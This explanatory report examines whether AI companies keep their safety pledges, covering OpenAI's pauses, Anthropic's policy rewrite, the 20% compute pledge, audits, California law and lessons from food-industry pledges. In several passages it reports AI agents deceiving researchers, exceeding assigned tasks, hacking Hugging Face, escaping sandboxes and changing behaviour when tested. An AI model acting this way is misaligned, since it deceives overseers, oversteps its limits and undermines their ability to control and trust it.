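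On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer. Hours later, it said it had again paused training of its latest models, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to release it in October. In internal tests the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

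It is hard to say whether OpenAI was keeping its promise to halt. In August it cited the Critical threshold as one reason for slowing down, but it didn't mention the halt clause. It also let some Astra training and testing continue under its strictest security rules.

That wasn't a clear breach, because OpenAI had said only that Astra might be Critical, and the clause requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold and described the stronger safeguards it required. OpenAI released the model that month. A company can therefore satisfy the halt clause quickly by deciding which safeguards are adequate, although the framework separately requires safeguards during development.

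By OpenAI's own account, the threshold changed its behavior. Once it thought Astra might be Critical, it began monitoring all use of the model with tools, not only its training and tests. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

The GPT-6.1 decision looks more like a judgement about one model. The 2025 framework sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not for deception or disobedience. It does require OpenAI to consider a model's tendency to undermine safeguards if the model is dangerous in one of those three areas, so the framework may have played a part. But it has no published minimum score for honesty, so outsiders would have struggled to show that OpenAI had broken a promise if it had released GPT-6.1 anyway.

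They also had little evidence that safety was the real reason for the August pause. Liu (刘, 2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, collected doubts from people online. Some suspected the pause was marketing, and others thought a company could use safety to explain a training run that was going badly. OpenAI's operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in a quarter, and some shareholders were disappointed with its revenue. A company under that pressure has more to lose from a delay, but also more reason to use safety as an excuse for a disappointing model.

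OpenAI most likely did hold back for safety reasons, but decided case by case when and for how long. The theory that safety was just an excuse doesn't fit GPT-6.1 very well, because admitting that a product deceived its makers is bad publicity, and OpenAI could have delayed the model without giving that reason.

These delays also weaken the argument that no company can stop alone. OpenAI did so more than once, though the August pause lasted only two weeks for most of the affected training. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It has not offered to accept such delays alone indefinitely. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for AI companies and governments to slow development together when safety falls behind.

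OpenAI may yet make a firmer promise. On the day it confirmed that it was shelving GPT-6.1, it published a paper on safety cases. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of a major reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into practice.

### How outsiders could see the changes

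Anthropic's revision was easy to find because the company numbers its policies and keeps the old ones online. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions from September 2023 to May 2026. For four of them it provides a "redline", a copy that marks every change from the previous version. It provides none for version 3.0, which changed the most. A redline might have been little use because Anthropic rewrote the whole document, but readers had to work out for themselves which promises were missing.

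Anthropic could have made this change easier to track. It promises in the policy to record how each version differs from the previous one in a change log, but the entry for version 3.0 calls the update "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement for a summary. In the announcement, Anthropic explains its reasons at length but never uses the word "pause". It acknowledged the change most clearly in the statement to Business Insider, confirming that it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause".

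Readers who compare texts can also get a company to clarify them. Readers commented on version 3.0, and five weeks later Anthropic published version 3.1, which clarified that a "highly capable" model must double the pace of AI progress as a whole. Under the earlier wording, doubling researchers' productivity could have been enough. This definition determines when the remaining promises to delay apply. Anthropic also added that it was still free to pause whenever it saw fit. Any company is free to do that, which shows how little of the old obligation remains.

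OpenAI also numbers the versions of its framework and includes a change log. In August it announced that it would revise the framework but had not yet written the new version, which gave outsiders time to save the old one. Constantin (2026) reported the plan the same day in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* and pointed out that the plan came after Astra had neared the Critical threshold.

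### Backsliding or honest correction?

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic calls the policy a "living document" that it always meant to revise. The Seoul commitments also let companies change their approach if they publicly explain why.

The revision can reasonably be called honest, because Anthropic announced it, gave reasons, and kept the old versions available. Anthropic had never fully defined the safeguards for its higher safety levels, and it acknowledged that it could have defined them so that compliance was easy. The pause clause would then have stayed in the policy without ever forcing a pause, and the weakening would have been much less visible. Trackers that treat announced revisions as harshly as hidden ones give companies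 a reason to hide their revisions.

An unrealistic promise can also do harm. Governments and the public may put off their own measures because they think a company will stop when it does not intend to.

A promise to pause AI development is useful only if it holds when the company has strong reasons not to pause. According to Semafor, a board member wrote that the new policy avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Ulysses told his crew to tie him to the mast because he knew he would later want to steer towards the Sirens. A company that can drop its promise when competition gets intense has promised to pause only when it has little to lose.

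Anthropic must also have expected competition. It says it recognised when it wrote the first policy that some later safeguards would probably be "difficult or impossible" to achieve alone, and it hoped governments would be helping by the time they were needed. The pause clause covered the possibility that governments wouldn't help, and Anthropic removed the clause once that looked likely.

The timing also invites suspicion. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the policy's next threshold for automating AI research, but said it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. Anthropic says it wanted to make the change before reaching the higher levels, which is better than waiting until it had broken a rule. But a company usually learns that a threshold is badly drawn when it gets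 close to it, which is also when it has most to gain from moving it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic changed the policy because the threshold was flawed or because the company stood to gain.

Earlier revisions raise the same problem on a smaller scale. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests were worse. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third safety level, it excluded more kinds of insider from the threats that level had to protect against. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that theft wasn't the main danger at that level. Both explanations are reasonable, but both changes made the policy easier to comply with. Other revisions made it stricter, such as one in April 2026 that let the oversight trust request outside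 reviews of the risk reports.

The February revision counts as backsliding if that means any weakening of a pledge, however good the reasons. Anthropic replaced a promise to pause with a promise to explain why it was continuing. It deserves credit for announcing the change, but would deserve more if the announcement had plainly said that the pause commitment was gone.

Whether the correction was also wise depends partly on how well the new system works. In April Anthropic reported that it had met two of its new safety goals by launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how long it should keep data, but outsiders have no independent evidence of either.

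## Checks on AI companies that need inside access or legal force

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than humans. Only OpenAI has the records needed to check that promise, such as how many chips each team used and for how long. Outsiders learned what happened because people who knew the work talked to journalists.

### The 20% computing pledge

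OpenAI announced the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), along with a new team called Superalignment. It promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" ("compute" means computing power). OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to six people familiar with the team's work, it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely rejected the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. The six spoke anonymously, but Jan Leike, who had co-led the team and resigned that month, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. *OpenAI #16*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a later New Yorker article in which four people put the team's share at 1% to 2%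 of the company's compute. According to the article, when Leike complained, OpenAI's chief technology officer told him the commitment had never been realistic.

The wording makes it hard to say whether OpenAI broke the promise. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it would get 5% a year for four years, 20% every year, or most of the total in the last year. If OpenAI could leave most of the total until the last year, it has until July 2027 to keep the promise.

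The pledge also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose that was 100 units, of which OpenAI pledged 20. If the company used 1,000 units over the next four years, those 20 would be 2% of the total. So if the New Yorker's figure of 1% to 2% is a share of everything OpenAI was using, it doesn't prove a breach. The claim by Kahn's sources is stronger, because they compared the team's share with what OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

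In July 2024, members of the U.S. Senate asked OpenAI how it would dedicate 20% of "its computing resources" to safety research, a much larger promise than the original. OpenAI replied that it was keeping its commitment, which had always applied to safety work across the company and not to one team. The original announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute". But the 20% was for superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI much smarter than humans to do what people intend, and OpenAI had described that work as additional to its efforts to make current products safer. Its reply referred to "AI safety" over "a multi-year period", a broader purpose with no end date. OpenAI could settle most of the dispute by publishing how much compute it had secured by July 2023 and how much of that has gone to superintelligence alignment.

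### Who can see inside

Several kinds of people can check claims like this one from the inside, but the company controls most of their access.

| Who checks | Who grants access | Who pays | What they may publish | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testers | The company, unless a law requires it | Taxpayers | Findings that don't reveal sensitive details | The company or the government |
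| Invited reviewers | The company | The company or the reviewers' donors | What their agreement allows | Usually the company |
| Auditors | The company | The company | Usually what the company agrees to | The company, when the contract allows |
| Employees | The company | The company | Little, except what the law protects | Either side |

The UK AI Security Institute, the best-known government tester, can examine a model before release only if the developer provides it in time. Google gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro after releasing it to the public. The institute doesn't depend on fees from the companies it tests, but OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund the institute created. The grant pays for independent research rather than tests of OpenAI's models, so the conflict of interest is modest.

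Even a tester with full access to a model could misjudge it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour.

Invited reviewers can examine a company's practices as well as its models. In METR's October 2026 review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, the reviewers found gaps and OpenAI reported changes. But a company that fears an embarrassing result need not invite anyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a more permanent arrangement that would give outside teams "employee-like access" to verify that companies keep their safety commitments, according to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress that would require companies to admit outside evaluators. Transformer's *The strongest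 AI bills yet* (2026) still listed the bill as a proposal on 4 December.

Employees see the most of what happens inside a company, but they also have the most to lose by speaking out. Kahn's sources feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements had a clause that let it take back the shares of former staff who criticised it or even admitted that the clause existed. After Vox reported this, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he hadn't known about the clause, that the company had never used it, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". OpenAI later said it had updated its documents. In August 2024 the US senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman about the company's non-disclosure agreements.

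Staff also see only part of the company. Members of the Superalignment team knew how much compute they had received, but they may not have known how much other teams used on the same problem, which OpenAI says should count.

### Hiring a reviewer to check the framework

A company can also pay an outsider to check whether it follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work. These reviews don't assess whether the framework itself is good enough. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews when the paper came out.

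Homewood and colleagues describe three levels of rigour.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and specialists in the field |
| Evidence | Public documents and organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also technical systems, such as monitoring tools and code |
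| Method | Read the framework as written | Turn it into a short list of checks | Turn it into a full list of checks |
| Published | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company falls short | No delay to its plans | Some delays until it complies in a few key areas | Some delays until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every year | Every year |

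Outsiders would learn almost nothing new from the minimalist version. It might even mislead them, because they could take it as a good sign that one of the world's largest accounting firms had reviewed a company's safety. The middle version is the first in which the public would learn whether the company passed.

No type of firm is ideal. The Big Four (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) know how to run compliance reviews and guard secrets but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR know the models but had never done a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest combining them, though this makes contracts more complicated and can blur who is responsible for a mistake. METR staff helped write the paper, so the authors have some interest in which firms are chosen.

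The costs of a review include the reviewers' fees, which rise with the length of the work, and the time of managers, lawyers and the staff whom the reviewers interview. Some of these costs are the same for small and large companies. A company can save money by appointing one person to deal with the reviewers and by fixing obvious problems before the reviewers arrive.

Reviewers can also leak what they see. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found third parties caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access data belonging to Capital One, a bank. Companies can reduce this risk by logging every file a reviewer opens and keeping the most sensitive files in a supervised room.

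Making sure that the result is honest is harder. A reviewer who wants to keep a large client has a reason to be lenient, especially one who also sells that client other services. Employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, or because a record that the company knew about a danger could help someone sue the company. Private interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers would help reduce the fear of retaliation.

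Even an honest reviewer cannot check a vague promise. Someone with access to all of OpenAI's records could not have judged whether the company kept its 20% pledge without first deciding how to calculate the 20%. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers list every commitment too unclear to check, so that the company can rewrite it.

### A standards body run by the companies

News emerged in September 2026 that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a shared standards body. The talks began before Amodei publicly called for joint testing and auditing that month, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Rubio-Licht traces the idea to an essay that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are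 working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. The companies had at first wanted federal oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). By late September they planned to go ahead without it and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

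Without government oversight, the new body would lack much of what makes FINRA effective. American brokers that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business. A federal agency supervises FINRA. An AI company could leave a voluntary body as easily as the soy traders left their moratorium, and some companies may never join. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

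A shared body could still be useful. If every member had to pass the same tests, their results could be compared, and no company could choose the easiest reviewer. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change what companies do. Someone also has to set standards, tell the right people about failures and make companies fix them.

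### California's SB 53

A law can turn a company's promise into a legal duty. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company will prevent catastrophes, defined as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law also bans misleading statements about compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

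As passed, the law lets companies change their frameworks, but they must publish any important change within 30 days and justify it. It also protects employees who work on severe risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to a manager who can act on it. The largest developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. Under such a law, Kahn's sources could have reported the broken 20% pledge to the attorney general if OpenAI had made it in its framework rather than in a blog post.

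Within weeks, the Midas Project made the first public accusation, saying that the disputed release of GPT-5.3-Codex had broken both the law and OpenAI's own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied. OpenAI read the framework as exempting models that can't work independently for long periods, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that ability.

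The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed by early December 2026. It is therefore still unclear how a court would read an ambiguous framework. If courts accept a company's own later explanation of the text, the duty to follow the framework will be weak. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by clarifying the text before the release.

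The law's reporting rule is also narrow. Companies must tell a state office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the office doesn't have to tell the public. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the rule did not apply when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July. The rule covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it exempts the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. OpenAI disclosed the hack anyway, after Hugging Face announced the breach.

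### Suing over misleading statements

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older laws to pursue OpenAI over the same hack. He subpoenaed the company in September and said he was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

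The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models in secure, constantly monitored environments, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If he wins, a company's public assurances about safety could be enforceable in California even where no AI law covers them.

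OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), which cites the complaint. Even a subpoena doesn't guarantee full disclosure, though. Bonta says OpenAI answered mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

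OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson said that the suit singled out the company for a problem every major AI company has found, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI also promised to keep working with Bonta's office. The court has not yet decided the case.

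The financial penalties could be small. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI and the foundation that controls it. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

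### The EU's code of practice

The European Union combines a law with a voluntary code. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties, partly by writing a safety framework and giving it to the EU's AI Office. Homewood and colleagues describe a draft of the code that also recommended that companies assess whether they will follow their frameworks.

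Companies that sell in the EU can refuse to sign the code, but they still have to comply with the Act. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Where they haven't signed, they have to show compliance in some other way. A company therefore gains little by rejecting the code just to avoid being held to a promise.

The duties began in August 2025, and the Act's timetable allows the Commission to impose fines from August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million, far more than California can seek for a single violation of SB 53. The AI Office can also demand documents and access to a model, while the UK institute can only request them.

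### OpenAI's memorandum with the attorney general

In October 2025 OpenAI made safety promises so that the attorneys general of California and Delaware would not oppose its plan to restructure its business. After investigating for a year and a half, California Attorney General Bonta obtained concessions, including that "safety will be prioritized", as he put it in his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The two sides set out the terms in a signed memorandum.

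The memorandum left a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the business. It required the foundation to appoint another director who does not sit on the company's board, and to staff and fund a safety committee. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, calls the agreement binding and says the committee must review each model's safety and security.

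A year later, critics of the restructuring published the *OpenAI Report Card*. They concede that OpenAI met the requirement for a new director about six weeks before the deadline by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. They object that nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. The overlap may be a good reason for a stricter agreement, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI broke this one.

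The critics' case on safety mixes breaches with other complaints. They say OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but one of the four is Superalignment, which OpenAI disbanded more than a year before signing. Their doubts about the safety committee are more relevant. They cite a coalition that questions whether a few part-time directors can do the job, though outsiders can't see how the committee works. OpenAI can point to Christiano's appointment and the safeguards it has added since the hack. It also asked California's governor to add shutdown controls and independent audits to SB 53. The critics acknowledge this request but note that OpenAI's own reforms remain voluntary.

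At the end of 2026, Bonta was both OpenAI's opponent in court and the official who could hold it to the memorandum. Unlike people who write report cards, he can demand the committee's records. The memorandum will be a better check if he publishes what he finds.

### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

If a court can punish a company for breaking a promise, the company has a reason to promise less. SB 53 leaves room for this because it lets each company decide most of what its framework says. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law's standard to Nolan as adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. A company could comply by promising very little, or by using words like "may" wherever a court might otherwise find a duty.

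The timing of recent changes only partly fits the objection. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it blamed competition and the lack of effective regulation. Companies were also weakening promises that nobody could enforce before California passed the law. OpenAI, for example, added its exception for rivals in April 2025.

Losing some ambitious promises may be acceptable. A modest promise that a company has to keep can protect people better than an ambitious one it can drop, and it gives a truer picture of what the company will do. The loss is serious if companies would have kept the ambitious promises anyway, or if the public stops pressing for them once a law exists.

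Lawmakers can also limit how far companies retreat from their pledges. The EU sets the basic duties itself, so a company can't escape them by writing a weaker framework. Its deforestation law will likewise apply to companies that never made a forest pledge. OpenAI made its promises in the California memorandum in return for something, so it can't simply rewrite them on its website.

Enforcement could also make companies less willing to look for problems, since a review that finds a danger creates evidence for a lawsuit. This is a stronger reason to require outside reviews than to drop penalties. If reviews are voluntary, a careful company takes on a legal risk that a careless company avoids by not commissioning a review.

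## What the egg, forest and AI cases share and where they differ

Of the pledges covered so far, only those on cage-free eggs and Amazon soy have good independent evidence of their results. In the table, reported figures are the ones that trackers or companies publish, and independent figures come from evidence that the companies don't control.

| Pledge | Who checks | Evidence | Reported figure | Best independent figure | How a retreat came to light |
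|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cage-free eggs | Campaign groups | Company announcements, suppliers, some audits | 64% of pledges due by 2025 kept (earlier, 92% of those due by 2024) | In the US, at most 61–67% of the promised eggs | Companies' own figures; campaigners who had the old wording |
| Better Chicken Commitment | Campaign groups | Company reports, outside verification | 6% of pledges due by 2025 kept | None | Missing progress reports |
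| Forest 500 commodities | Global Canopy | Companies' public documents | 24% of companies report over half their volume of at least one commodity as deforestation-free | None | Changes in documents from year to year |
| Amazon soy | Traders and campaign groups together | Satellite images, audits | Almost no soy on newly cleared forest | 35% less deforestation where soy could expand | A governor's announcement; a public member list |
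| Cattle in Pará | Prosecutors, using auditors whom slaughterhouses pay | Sales, land and satellite records | 5.4% of audited cattle irregular | None that covers indirect suppliers | Companies missing from the audits |
| White House AI commitments | Researchers, journalists | Companies' public documents | Average score of 52–54% | None | Journalists' questions and leaks |
| Seoul AI frameworks | Non-profit groups | Published frameworks | 56–75% of original signers published one | None on whether they follow it | Differences between versions |
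| Promises to pause AI | Readers, index reviewers | Published policies | None | None | Company announcements; archived versions |
| OpenAI's 20% of computing power | Journalists | Insiders' accounts | OpenAI says it is keeping the promise | None; insiders put one team at 1–2% of total use | Insiders who talked to journalists |

### Patterns and exceptions

Companies keep simple pledges more often than complex ones. The fulfilment rate is 64% for cage-free egg pledges and 6% for the Better Chicken Commitment, though cost explains part of that difference, so the comparison can't show how much simplicity matters by itself. The Seoul commitments show a similar gap within one promise. At least nine of the sixteen original signers published a framework, but The Midas Project found that ten of the sixteen had fallen short on some component, leaving six that had not. OpenAI's computing pledge is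 an exception. It was short and contained a number, but insiders say the team announced alongside it never got close to the promised 20%.

Reported rates also tend to exceed the change that outsiders can measure, though only the egg and soy rows allow a test of this. For eggs, campaigners reported a worldwide rate of 92% in 2025, against a ceiling of 61–67% by volume in the US. For soy, people other than soy farmers also clear forest, so the gap isn't a sign of cheating. Disclosure scores can instead be too low, as the 17% for protecting model weights probably is.

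Retreats from egg pledges clustered around the 2025 deadline, partly because trackers check most closely then. The soy traders had no deadline and left when membership began to cost them tax benefits. Anthropic's pause promise also had no deadline, and the company dropped it as its models approached one of its thresholds. In all three cases, companies retreated when keeping their promises was becoming a greater burden, and a deadline is the most predictable time for that to happen.

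### Which lessons carry over to AI

An inspector can see whether a hen is in a cage, but deciding whether an AI company's safeguards are "adequate" takes judgement, and OpenAI's halt clause leaves that judgement to OpenAI. Dividing a promise into yes-or-no questions only partly solves this problem. Wang and colleagues report that when two researchers did this for the White House commitments, they disagreed on about a quarter of the scores. The lessons from tracking egg pledges apply best to plain facts, such as whether a company published a safety report by the day of a release, but a tracker that covers only such facts will miss much of what matters.

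AI companies also have to repeat safety testing for every model, whereas a restaurant chain that has gone cage-free can mostly keep buying from the same suppliers. Cattle pledges are closer to AI pledges in this respect. JBS passed the 2019 audit in Pará and failed the next one, so a tracker that marked its pledge "fulfilled" in 2019 would have been out of date a year later. Averages can also mislead, because the one model a company fails to test may be the dangerous one, even if it tested the other nine properly and has a 90% record.

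Satellites can photograph soy fields, though monitoring also misses parts of farming, such as the ranches where calves spend their first months. Outsiders can count the days between an AI model's release and its safety report, and they can run public tests on the model once it is available. But they can't see the company's internal testing before release, which many of the AI promises are about.

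There are so few AI developers that statistics about them are nearly useless. One company moves the rate for the sixteen Seoul signers by six percentage points, whereas trackers have followed more than a thousand food companies. But the small number also means that one person can read every AI safety framework.

Each refusal also matters more in AI. When a supermarket goes cage-free, hens benefit whatever its competitors do. If one AI developer skips its safeguards and causes a catastrophe, the other developers' precautions may make little difference. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, was more hopeful in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin. He argued that several responsible companies could use their AI systems to detect and counter dangerous ones, and that the side with 90% of the resources usually wins. The soy pact covered about that share of its market, but some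 of the AI companies that would have to join such an effort have never published a framework.

### Whether AI customers switch

Many AI customers switched in early 2026. On 27 February Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours later, with similar limits. The next day Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in a day, according to the app-data company Sensor Tower (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman conceded that the company shouldn't have rushed the announcement. He said the company would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After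 OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*.

The lasting effect is harder to judge. ChatGPT's share of the AI assistant market fell from more than 50% at the start of the year to 46.4% by the end of May, while Claude had 10.3%, according to *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (Pearl, 2026). But ChatGPT had also started showing ads, and its monthly users were still up 62% from a year earlier. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* notes that most of those who left were free users, though many paying customers also cancelled. The boycott campaign QuitGPT claims 4 million participants, but its count seems to include anyone who ticked at least one of several boxes on its website, only one of which was for cancelling a subscription.

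*Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites this surge to suggest that Anthropic's mission and its commercial interests may coincide more than critics assumed. That may be true of military contracts, but it doesn't follow for safety pledges. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause only days earlier, and customers flocked to it anyway. Most of them had probably never heard of the promise. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks the danger that AI could destroy humanity lowest among its potential concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

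Customers had also forced OpenAI to back down in August 2025, but over a product change. The company replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5, then quickly brought GPT-4o back for paying users after an outcry, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) reports that some of the protesters had spent a lot of time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around it. People who depend on a model that much seem unlikely to stop using it over a safety report published three weeks late.

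Large customers have more power, but they may use it against a pledge. Because Anthropic stuck to its restrictions, the Pentagon threatened to label it a supply chain risk, which would also have barred companies that work with the US government from working with Anthropic. The state of Mato Grosso similarly punished soy traders for staying in the moratorium by withdrawing their tax benefits.

### Whether animal campaigners' methods would work

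In *Corporate campaigns work*, Harris (2023) argued that AI safety groups should copy animal campaigners. In animal advocacy, some groups cooperate with companies while others, such as The Humane League, threaten them with bad publicity. Harris thought AI safety had experts at one end and a few small protest groups at the other, but lacked full-time organisations that keep up pressure on particular companies. He also cited opponents of the death penalty, who had disrupted the supply of drugs for lethal injections, and the pressure that had probably sped up Starbucks's move to Fair Trade coffee. Among other things, he proposed that AI safety donors pay for experienced animal campaigners to work temporarily at AI safety groups.

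Part of Harris's evidence has weakened, because the 88% fulfilment rate he quoted for cage-free pledges has since fallen to 64%. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and considers the egg campaigns its most successful programme, makes a similar argument with a lower figure, "like 50%, maybe more". He thinks the campaigns worked because the pledge was cheap, so a company would sign to get rid of ten protesters. He wants people to work out which AI safety measures are cheap enough for companies to adopt in the same way. His explanation fits the difference between egg and chicken-meat pledges, but he isn't neutral about how hard to push AI companies because, as he points out, he is married to Anthropic's president.

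Tyler Johnston, who had just left The Humane League and later founded the Midas Project, replied to Harris with two doubts. First, he reasoned that a company gives in when fighting the campaign would cost more than meeting the demand. A food company can estimate what cage-free eggs will cost, but an AI company that falls behind its rivals might lose almost everything. Harris answered that this risk also strengthens campaigners, because even a few months' disruption is a serious threat in a close race. Johnston accepted the point. But it applies only to campaigners who can slow a company down, and a protest outside an office doesn't obviously do that.

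His other doubt was that AI safety had no precise demand to make of companies. Someone who asks a company to accept outside audits has to say who the auditors are, what they will examine and which models the audits cover. Without those details, companies will promise something vague, and Johnston gave the White House commitments as an example. He suggested a solution that animal groups had already used. When they wanted slower-growing chickens but didn't know which breeds were best, they asked companies to promise to use whichever breeds a certifier later approved. An AI company could likewise promise to run the tests that a trusted certifier approves and to publish the results.

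That would give campaigners something to ask for, but it wouldn't make the promise easier to keep, as producers' resistance to slower-growing breeds shows.

The objection that AI campaigners lack a precise demand is weaker now than it was in 2023. They can ask companies for a safety framework by a certain date, a report on the day of each model release, or a yearly compliance review with a published result. But there is still no agreed standard for how safe a model has to be.

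### Campaigns against AI companies since then

The AI campaigns have had small results so far. The Midas Project began with Cognition, the start-up behind a coding agent called Devin, partly because it thought a small company couldn't ignore the pressure. AI Agent Index's *Devin* lists the product's safety policies as "Unknown" and shows no concessions by Cognition. After PauseAI's open letter, Google named three more of its outside testers.

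The amendment to OpenAI's Pentagon contract was a bigger concession, and it followed the largest customer revolt. QuitGPT still wants OpenAI executives to stop donating to Trump and the technology industry's political funds, and wants the company to prohibit the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. An organiser interviewed in *Raving Against the Machine* said the boycott would end only when the demands were "met and verified". The demands are more precise than most AI safety demands, but none is about testing models or pausing development. No campaign appears to have made an AI company hold back a model.

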